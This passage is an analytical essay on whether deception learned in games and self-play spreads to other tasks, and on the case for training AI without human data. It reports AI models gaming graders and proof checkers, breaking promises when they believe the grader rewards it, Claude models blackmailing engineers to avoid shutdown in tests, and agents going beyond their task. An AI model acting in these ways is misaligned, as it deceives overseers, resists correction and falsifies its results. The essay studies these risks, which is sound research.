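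The researchers scored the agents on a set of test tasks. An agent could win by misleading its opponent or by moving faster and get the same score, so the scores don't show whether any agent learned to deceive. Nobody seems to have used games that reward misleading others to train an agent without human data, then checked whether it also misleads others in games that don't reward it.

### Kuhn poker as training for a language model

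Language models can answer questions, so researchers can test them for honesty outside a game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn's three-card poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model wrote out its reasoning before every move, and its only reward was the result of the game.

They then gave the models eight reasoning tests, six of them in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 34.0 per cent before self-play, 43.4 after playing only Kuhn poker and 44.5 after playing all three games. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7. Some other models gained much less. One that had already trained on reasoning problems rose from 60.4 to 61.8.

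Some ways of reasoning seem to have carried over from games to mathematics. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three of them in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72 per cent of games and 71 per cent of maths solutions. They calculated expected values, the one most closely tied to betting, in 78 per cent of games but only 28 per cent of maths solutions.

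The models also played games they hadn't trained on. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to persuade the other to choose the false statement from a pair. In Pig Dice, players decide when to stop rolling. The table shows how often the models beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Self-play training | Truth and Deception | Pig Dice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Noughts and crosses | 79.9% | 97.6% |
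| Kuhn poker | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| Negotiation | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| All three | 84.0% | 99.8% |

Training on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information, improved play at Truth and Deception almost as much as training on poker did. When the three models that had each trained on one game played Truth and Deception against one another, the poker model came last, winning 45.4 per cent of its games. Bluffing practice therefore doesn't explain much of the improvement. The untrained model was probably bad at games in general, since it won less often at noughts and crosses than a player choosing random moves.

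Truth and Deception rewards lying, so even a large advantage from poker training wouldn't have shown that a habit of misleading had spread to other tasks. The reasoning tests don't reward lying, but they couldn't have shown this either because they don't measure honesty.

### Games with hidden roles

In *social deduction games*, a few players have a secret role and the others try to identify them by talking and voting. The players with the secret role have to mislead the others in words, so these games resemble ordinary deception more than poker does.

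In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), language models played 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the rest of a crew. The impostors gave slightly more explanations and denials than the other players. They were evasive more often than they lied outright, especially under pressure from other players, but this rarely helped them win.

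*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia between copies of GPT-4o with 28 games between people. A detector built on GPT-4-Turbo guessed from the transcripts which players were mafia, and it did worse on the GPT-4o games. Kao treats this as a sign that GPT-4o deceived more skilfully than people did, but the detector might be better at noticing how people give themselves away, or the copies of GPT-4o might all have sounded alike.

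Neither experiment tested whether playing changed the models' honesty afterwards. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on hidden-role games with reinforcement learning, then tested them on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which telling the truth can conflict with a model's goal. Outright falsification fell from 62 to 47 per cent of dialogues.

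This is the opposite of what we would expect if a habit of deception spread to other tasks. One possible reason is that most players in a hidden-role game are on the side that wins by working out the truth. After training, the share of speeches in which models cited specific evidence rose from 11 to 17 per cent in the games they had practised, and from 1 to 21 per cent in Spyfall.

A lot of falsification remains, and a model could lower its score by becoming evasive, as Milkowski's impostors were. The result may also depend on which games the researchers chose, since a game in which every player profits from lying could have a different effect.

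The models also became more specialised as training went on. Beyond 180 training steps, their win rate in the games they practised rose from 81.1 to 85.6 per cent, but in other games it fell from 54.4 to 44.7 per cent. A habit that carries over to new tasks after brief training might not do so after longer training.

### Habits that do spread

Training on other material suggests that both good and bad habits can carry over to new tasks. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to encourage traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvement persisted under adversarial attempts to undo it.

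*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. This is stronger evidence for the worry that learned deception carries over than anything from poker or Stratego, because the bad behavior appeared where nobody had rewarded it.

Bluffing differs from cheating on a coding test because the rules of poker allow bluffing, whereas the developers of a coding task don't want the model to cheat. Højmark and colleagues say that the bad behaviour spreads less when developers narrow the gap between what they want and what they reward, although this doesn't always prevent the spread. If the same applies to games, a model that learns to bluff where bluffing is allowed may be less likely to become dishonest elsewhere, but nobody has shown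 this for poker.

### Why training can spread a trait that nobody rewards

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) looks at how a trait can become more common without being part of the reward. In its simplest experiment, a small program chose among actions of varying quality and was rewarded only for quality. Some actions also had an irrelevant trait, which became more common when it tended to occur in better actions and rarer when it tended to occur in worse ones.

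The replicator dynamics, the rule behind DeepNash's algorithm, show why. Let $z(a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is misleading and 0 otherwise, so that the average $\bar z$ is the share of actions that mislead. Multiplying the rule by $z(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\tau} = \sum_a p(a)\,\big[Q(a)-\bar Q\big]\,z(a) = \mathrm{Cov}(z, Q),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average reward. This is a simple form of the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are misleading, and they earn 0.1 more on average than the others. The covariance is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.016$, so misleading answers become more common. It makes no difference whether they earn more because they mislead or for some other reason. If no answers are misleading, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread.

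The equation covers one task at a time. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Varied training may be one of these pressures, because spreading a fixed amount of training over more tasks gives a model less practice at any trick that works in only one of them.

Suppose a developer can run 1,000 practice attempts, split equally among tasks. With ten tasks, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 attempts' worth of practice. With a hundred tasks, it gets ten. A strategy that works in every task gets 1,000 attempts' worth in both cases, provided that practising it in one task also strengthens it in the others.

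Misleading people isn't obviously useful across many tasks. It helps only when someone else's beliefs affect the score, and in a maths problem with a checkable answer there is nobody to mislead. But working out what the grader (the automated process that scores the answers) will reward can help in almost any task.

### Dishonesty that depends on the reward

Højmark's team calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the two conflict. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each, one on each of two sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who prefer honesty. The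 second described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Putting the grader's preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might then have realised it was being tested.

Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
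|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before it learned from either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke the promise more often than either copy did, so it was not especially honest to begin with. The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew during training. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests. For these tests, the invented documents gave the grader and other authorities, such as users, opposing preferences about coding style, including which kind of quotation marks to use.

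The late checkpoint kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, which a fixed habit of misleading can't explain. A model like this could be honest in one task and dishonest in the next without having learned to lie in either, as long as it carried over the practice of working out what earns reward.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it makes it risky to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

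### The models had already read about lying

All of these language models had learned from huge amounts of human text before the training that researchers studied. That text contains lies, advice on bluffing and stories about con artists, so a model may have learned how deception works before any game rewarded the model for deceiving.

If a language model starts lying in new tasks after playing games, the games may have strengthened something it learned from people. In the Price equation, selection acts only on variation that already exists, and training similarly needs some instances of a behavior to reinforce. A poker program that begins with random play bluffs from its first hand, so training has bluffs to reinforce. A program that begins by producing random letters almost never writes a believable lie, but a language model can write one before it plays any games.

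Human text also contains many objections to lying, which may help explain why models falsified less after playing hidden-role games. A system trained without that text would start with neither the examples of lying nor the objections to it, so we can't tell from the language-model experiments whether its deception would spread more or less than theirs. A direct test would need something like the XLand agents, a way for them to send each other signals, and a mix of games that reward false signals and games that don't.

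## Does deception learned without human data undermine the case for restricted training?

*Restricted training* means training a system only on domains, such as mathematics or physics, that contain no information about people. Supporters hope such a system could do useful scientific work without knowing enough about people to manipulate them. But the poker and Stratego programs learned to bluff champions without knowing anything about people. How much this weakens the case for restricted training depends on what its supporters assume.

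### Why leave people out?

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue that developers should be wary of building advanced AI around *human models*, which predict what people believe, want or do. The reason they develop most is that people can check a system's work better if the system knows nothing about them.

Suppose a city asks an AI system to design its public transport. Reviewers first test the system on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking designs with persuasive arguments. If the system knows only about transport, looking good is decent evidence that a design is good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, some designs may look good because they suit the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. As the student's score rises, it becomes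 weaker evidence of how well they know the subject.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one design in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good designs and 5 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 good ones and 45 bad ones, so two-thirds of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the reviewers are just as careful, but the system has learned what impresses them, and half of its bad designs get through. They approve 90 good designs and 450 bad ones, so only one-sixth of the approved designs are good.

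Another reason to restrict training is that it makes manipulation harder. A system with a good psychological model of people can predict what mistakes they will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people accurately is only a small step from one that uses the model to manipulate them, so a mistake in building the first could produce the second.

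Restricted training also makes some of the worst outcomes less likely. If a programming error reversed a system's objective, a system built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, but one built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them, using an accurate model of what they are. Even if a system correctly pursued human values, outsiders could try to control it by threatening things people value.

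Kumar and Garrabrant have two more speculative concerns. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and because people pursue goals, a system that models them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own. They think modelling people adds only a little to the second risk.

Under a proposal called *STEM AI*, developers would apply this argument by training a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then inspecting its neural network to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. This may be easier than inspecting a system that has to understand people to help them. That system will reason about people whether it is honest or manipulative, so an inspector has to tell the two apart. If a system should be reasoning only about physics, any sign that it is reasoning about people would be a warning.

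### What restricted training would cost

Leaving people out of the training data doesn't make human review completely independent. If reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers will change the system and try again, and they may settle on a version whose flaws the reviewers can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but consider it a weaker pressure than training because it acts less often. Engineers might go through dozens of versions of a system, while training can update it millions of times.

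Information about people also gets into problems that seem unrelated to them. A transport system has to suit its passengers, so its designer needs to know something about them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about whoever set it.

The loss of usefulness may be a bigger drawback. A program that proves theorems can't identify which theorems would make the world better. People would have to turn their goals into precise technical problems without help from a system that understands what they mean, and such specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant also accept that modelling people may be the best way to perform some tasks. They don't regard their arguments as decisive, and mainly want researchers to work more on a neglected approach.

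STEM AI has two problems of its own. First, it couldn't help with research on making AI do what people want, because that research involves thinking about people. It might therefore speed up the development of more powerful AI without making it safer. Second, a system limited to technical problems could still design one that isn't, and the restrictions on the first wouldn't automatically apply to the second.

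A system that learns to reason from scratch may also reason in ways people find hard to follow. Human examples and feedback on each step of its work would make its reasoning more familiar, but would also give it information about people.

### Filtering human text

Most of today's advanced systems are language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human text. Researchers have therefore tried the milder restriction of removing only selected parts of that text before training. This works better for removing facts than for changing behaviour.

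In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through further training. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Anthropic used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information from training data, and its model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance, without otherwise making it less capable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents.

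Filtering has been less successful at stopping models from producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a few documents, but not for general tendencies, which a model can learn without any particular fact.

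If they are right, filtering is a poor way to restrict training. Few documents explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but almost all contain information about what people want, fear and believe. A developer who wanted a system to know nothing about people would have to start with data that contained no information about them, such as formal proofs or physics simulations.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a language model behave badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same text. For one, they removed about 9 per cent of the documents, including most discussion of AI, along with fiction about evil machines. For two others, they added invented documents about AI systems behaving badly or well in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the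 training text.

The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios. Each scenario offered two choices, one of which was *misaligned*, meaning that it went against what the assistant's developers would want. A model might, for example, have to choose between building a successor that follows its developers' goals and building one that only appears to. One set of scenarios was based on articles and a second on textbooks. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set but not the second.

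| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The models still differed after they had all received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also ended up better than the unfiltered one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct a tendency that the model already represents clearly.

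These were small models answering two-choice questions, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. A model that picks the right answer might also act differently when it has real tools. But the result raises a problem for restricted training, because the good examples worked by describing situations in which an AI could have deceived or disobeyed people and chose not to, and a system that has never read about people can't learn from them.

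*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding in a more capable model. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the models treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and followed expectations about how an AI in such a story behaves, most likely drawn from science fiction. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the behaviour Anthropic wants reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

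Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that good tendencies learned from text will survive enough training of another kind. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model that learns to achieve very hard objectives can bend its well-meaning thoughts to serve them. Neither adding good examples nor removing bad ones would necessarily prevent this, because the pressure comes from the later training.

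Other filters have narrower targets. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* proposes leaving out documents about how AI models work and how researchers try to detect dangerous ones. A model that hadn't read them would know less about its own workings and about the checks it would have to evade. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) removes examples using a program that forecasts how much a dataset will make a model misbehave. When this filter was applied to 1,000 ordinary chat examples that had passed content moderation, training on the remaining examples added the least misbehaviour in all four models tested, although a simpler classifier tied with it on one. Removing half the examples at random was the worst option for three of the four models, so the benefit didn't come from having less data.

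None of these experiments removed people from the training data, so they don't test restricted training directly. The poker and Stratego programs are a more direct test, but only within their games.

### Must a system learn deception from human examples?

AI systems can learn to deceive without copying people, contrary to what the simplest case for restricted training assumes. Libratus, Pluribus, DeepNash and Ataraxos all learned to bluff without any records of human play. In the betting game between A and B, CFR began by choosing at random and kept bluffing in its average strategy because bluffing was profitable.

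One objection is that people still influenced the programs. Brown and Sandholm chose Pluribus's bet sizes by hand, and a former champion helped the DeepNash team find weaknesses. But the betting game needs neither kind of help, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to produce a bluff.

A more serious objection is that a bluff isn't deception in the full sense, which requires an intention to cause a false belief. A table of probabilities may have no such intention. For safety, though, the effect on people usually matters more than the system's intent. If a system's misleading report leads engineers to approve an unsafe bridge, the bridge is just as dangerous whether or not the system meant to mislead them.

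People wrote the rules of poker, and those rules reward bluffing, so in a sense the programs did get deception from people. But they got it from the incentives in the rules, and removing human data leaves those incentives in place.

The poker and Stratego programs show that a system can learn to deceive without human data. This doesn't refute the main arguments for restricted training, which rest on the more modest claim that a system that knows less about people has less to manipulate them with. Kumar and Garrabrant say that manipulation is much easier with a good model of people, and the hope for STEM AI is that it would be far less able to trick people, not completely unable to.

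### Can a system deceive people without a model of them?

Deception learned without human data can undermine the case for restricted training in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, including people. As far as DeepNash and Ataraxos modelled their opponents at all, they started from a model of themselves, and that was enough to beat most people.

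But poker and Stratego are unusually easy settings for learning deception without human data. The rules list every move that either player can make, the players' interests are completely opposed, and neither can quit. Persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard is a very different problem, because the engineer can ask a colleague, demand evidence or ignore the request, and there is no complete list of what else they might do.

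Suppose a system gains 1 if a false report is believed and loses 4 if someone catches it. If people believe such reports with probability $p$, a false report pays when

$$p > 4(1-p), \qquad p > \tfrac{4}{5}.$$

In a small game with known payoffs, a program could calculate how often a sensible opponent should believe the report, but it couldn't do that for an engineer whose aims, habits and suspicions it doesn't know. For that, it would need information about people or many attempts, and each failed attempt would give people a reason to investigate.

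Diplomacy is closer to this situation than poker because its players need one another's trust. DORA, which learned without human data, did poorly among people, and the strongest agents relied on it. They needed the data mainly to cooperate, and nobody has measured how much it helped them deceive. But a player who can't cooperate or speak has few chances to betray anyone. This supports the modest case for restricted training wherever deception depends on language and trust.

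The protection would last only as long as the system remained ignorant. The models trained by O'Brien and colleagues resisted extensive further training on the missing subject, but filtering couldn't protect them when someone gave them the relevant documents to read. People working with a restricted system would constantly give it information about themselves, since their questions would show what they wanted and their corrections what they had noticed.

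The system would still have to gather that information, which takes time, and people monitoring it may notice. If a system vastly more capable than people had goals of its own, it would have a reason to learn about the people who could stop it, and it might need very little evidence to do so. Restricted training is therefore more useful when a system is only somewhat more capable than people.

A system can also do harm without persuading anyone. Breaking into a computer may depend on a flaw in its software, and hiding a file may depend only on which files the monitoring program checks. Pachocki describes an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the agents went beyond their task without trying to trick people into helping them. These agents had learned from human text, so the incident doesn't show what a restricted system would do. Restricted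 training might make hacking harder too, since knowing the mistakes people tend to make helps in finding flaws in their software, but it would probably hinder hacking less than manipulation.

### Does a subject without people give a system no reason to deceive?

This seems most plausible for proving theorems. A computer can check whether each step of a formal proof is valid. The prover has no opponent and no hidden information, so it would gain nothing by bluffing.

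Theorem provers have learned to exploit faults in the proof checker. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs. One command could report success without producing a properly verified theorem. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained with reinforcement learning, passed because of this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

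Another prover had a much larger problem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) explains that the checking system verified that the code was valid and the theorem unchanged, but let the prover edit the definitions and commands around the theorem. The prover learned to cheat by making such edits. The developers then wrote a stricter checker that examined the structure of each proof, trained again, and compared the two versions on 1,024 training problems.

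| Version of the prover | Passed the basic check |
|---|---|
| Trained with the loophole | 97.9% |
| Trained with the stricter checker | 69.8% |

The version that cheated looked much better to anyone who saw only the basic check. It wasn't competing against anyone, and it could benefit from cheating without being taught to.

Both provers are language models that had already learned from human text, and a prover trained from scratch might have taken longer to find the loopholes. But the reward came from a program, and exploiting it required knowledge of Lean, not of people.

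This can be called deception even though a proof checker has no beliefs, because people read the checker's results and believe them. The three faulty proofs counted as successes until someone looked more closely. The prover didn't need a model of those people, just as CFR doesn't need a model of B's thoughts.

A robot simulation from 2017 is the best-known example of a system that misled a grader by exploiting what the grader couldn't see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method, developed with DeepMind, in which people watch two short clips of a program's behaviour and choose the better one. The program learns to predict which behaviour people will prefer, then trains itself to produce it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

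The same method trained the simulated robot hand that learned to hover in front of the camera instead of grasping its target. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the human evaluators to judge depth.

The robot in this example hadn't learned from human movements or language, but its reward came from human judgements, so it was training on a model of what people approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant warn about this. On its own, the example therefore supports restricted training more than it counts against it.

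The trick, however, depended on the camera angle, not on anything peculiar to people. Suppose an automatic grader scores the robot from the same flat picture. When the robot tries to grasp the object, it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the grader scores every attempt correctly. When it hovers in front of the camera, the picture looks like a successful grasp 90 per cent of the time. Hovering averages a score of 0.9 and grasping 0.6, so training will favour hovering even if no person is involved.

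*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a general result about evaluators who see only part of what a system does. Let $J$ be how well a strategy really performs and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the score it receives from such an evaluator. The score can be too high in some cases and too low in others, so

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-},$$

where $E^{+}$ is how much the evaluator overestimates the strategy on average and $E^{-}$ is how much they underestimate it.

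When the strategy with the highest score and the one that really performs best are each best by only one standard, the first has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$, so it must have a larger $E^{+} - E^{-}$. The evaluator must therefore overestimate it more, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less. In the second case, the system gives up some real performance to make its good work easier to see, which the paper calls *overjustification*. Hovering is deceptive inflation because it scores 0.9 while its real performance is 0.

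The theorem concerns human evaluators, but the same arithmetic applies when the evaluator is a program. Training on a subject without people is safest when the grader observes everything that matters, because $E^{+}$ and $E^{-}$ are then both zero and the highest-scoring strategy is the best one. A sound proof checker comes close to this. Engineering is much harder to grade completely, because a simulation tests a bridge only under the loads the simulation's designers included, and a system can earn a high score with a bridge that would fail under other loads. STEM AI would train on both proofs and engineering problems.

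Even in pure mathematics, the incentive to deceive returns when systems compete. Suppose several copies of a theorem prover share a computer, and each reports how close it is to finishing in order to get more computing time. If each copy is rewarded only for its own proofs, a copy with a hopeless approach can gain by reporting that it is nearly finished. The program that divides up the time can't ignore all such reports, because some copies really are nearly finished. The copies are in much the same position as A, who can bet on a weak hand because B knows that some of A's bets are strong.

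Developers can remove this incentive by rewarding every copy when any one of them finds a proof. The copies then have the same interests, and a false report wastes time they could all have used.

### Would the skill stay in its domain?

Nobody has tested whether a system that learned to mislead without human data would also mislead people in an unrelated task. The evidence from language models is mixed, and those models had all been trained on text about lying.

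There is some reason to expect that a narrow system's skill won't transfer to other tasks. Using Ataraxos's network to write a report, for example, would require new inputs and outputs, and probably a great deal of new training.

A system capable of general scientific research would have fewer such limits, because it would have to read many kinds of problem, choose experiments and explain its results. Disguising a Scout as a Marshal would not help with this work, but choosing outputs for their effect on the evaluator could help in almost any task. If training rewarded that approach in games and on poorly checked engineering problems, the system might keep using it when the evaluator was a person.

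Restricted training also has to end at some point if people are going to use the system directly. Teaching it to explain its results in English would mean training it on human language, which would supply some of the knowledge the restriction had kept out. A useful experiment would be to train two systems on the same technical problems but give only one practice at games that reward bluffing, then teach both the same small amount of English and compare how honestly they report their results. If the system trained to bluff was less honest, developers would have to worry about its earlier training even though that training used no human data.

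### Would it help more to remove the rivals?

The games suggest that a developer should look at what training rewards as well as what the data contain. The same general method produced Ataraxos for Stratego and for Hanabi, both without human data. In Stratego, a player gains when the opponent misjudges a piece, but Hanabi players share one score, so misleading a teammate usually lowers it. Bluffing therefore becomes useful when opposed interests combine with hidden information, not through self-play alone. Chess players also have opposed interests, but both see the whole board, so a program that learns chess by self-play has no hidden position to misrepresent.

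This makes it possible to sort systems by what their training contains.

| | No rival with hidden information, and a grader that sees everything | A rival with hidden information, or a grader that misses something |
|---|---|---|
| **No human data** | A theorem prover trained from scratch with a sound checker | Ataraxos in Stratego |
| **Human data** | A language model trained only to predict text | Cicero |

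For a system trained from scratch, removing rivals and improving the grader probably matters more than removing human data. Ataraxos trained without human data and still learned to bluff because bluffing helped it win. Without that incentive, an occasional misleading move would be no more successful than any other mistake, so training would not tend to make it more common.

Language models, by contrast, can manipulate people without having practised against a rival, because they have read about others doing so. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the rewards in Claude's training had accidentally encouraged blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was what the model had learned from text, together with gaps in its safety training. Leaving games such as poker out of its training wouldn't have changed that text.

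Removing adversarial self-play would also leave the graders in place. A grader that misses much of what a system does is a less obvious incentive to deceive than poker, but a more common one. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's faulty proofs came from a weakness in a checker, and the robot hand exploited a camera.

Leaving out human text also has much greater drawbacks than restricting games and rewards. A developer training a system to do mathematics can easily leave out games with hidden information and make copies of the system share their rewards. Without human text, however, the system would lose most of what people have written about science, the language in which people could question it, and the kind of examples that made the models in Tice and colleagues' experiment choose the misaligned option less often. It would also know less about how to manipulate people, a benefit that changing the rewards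 can't provide.
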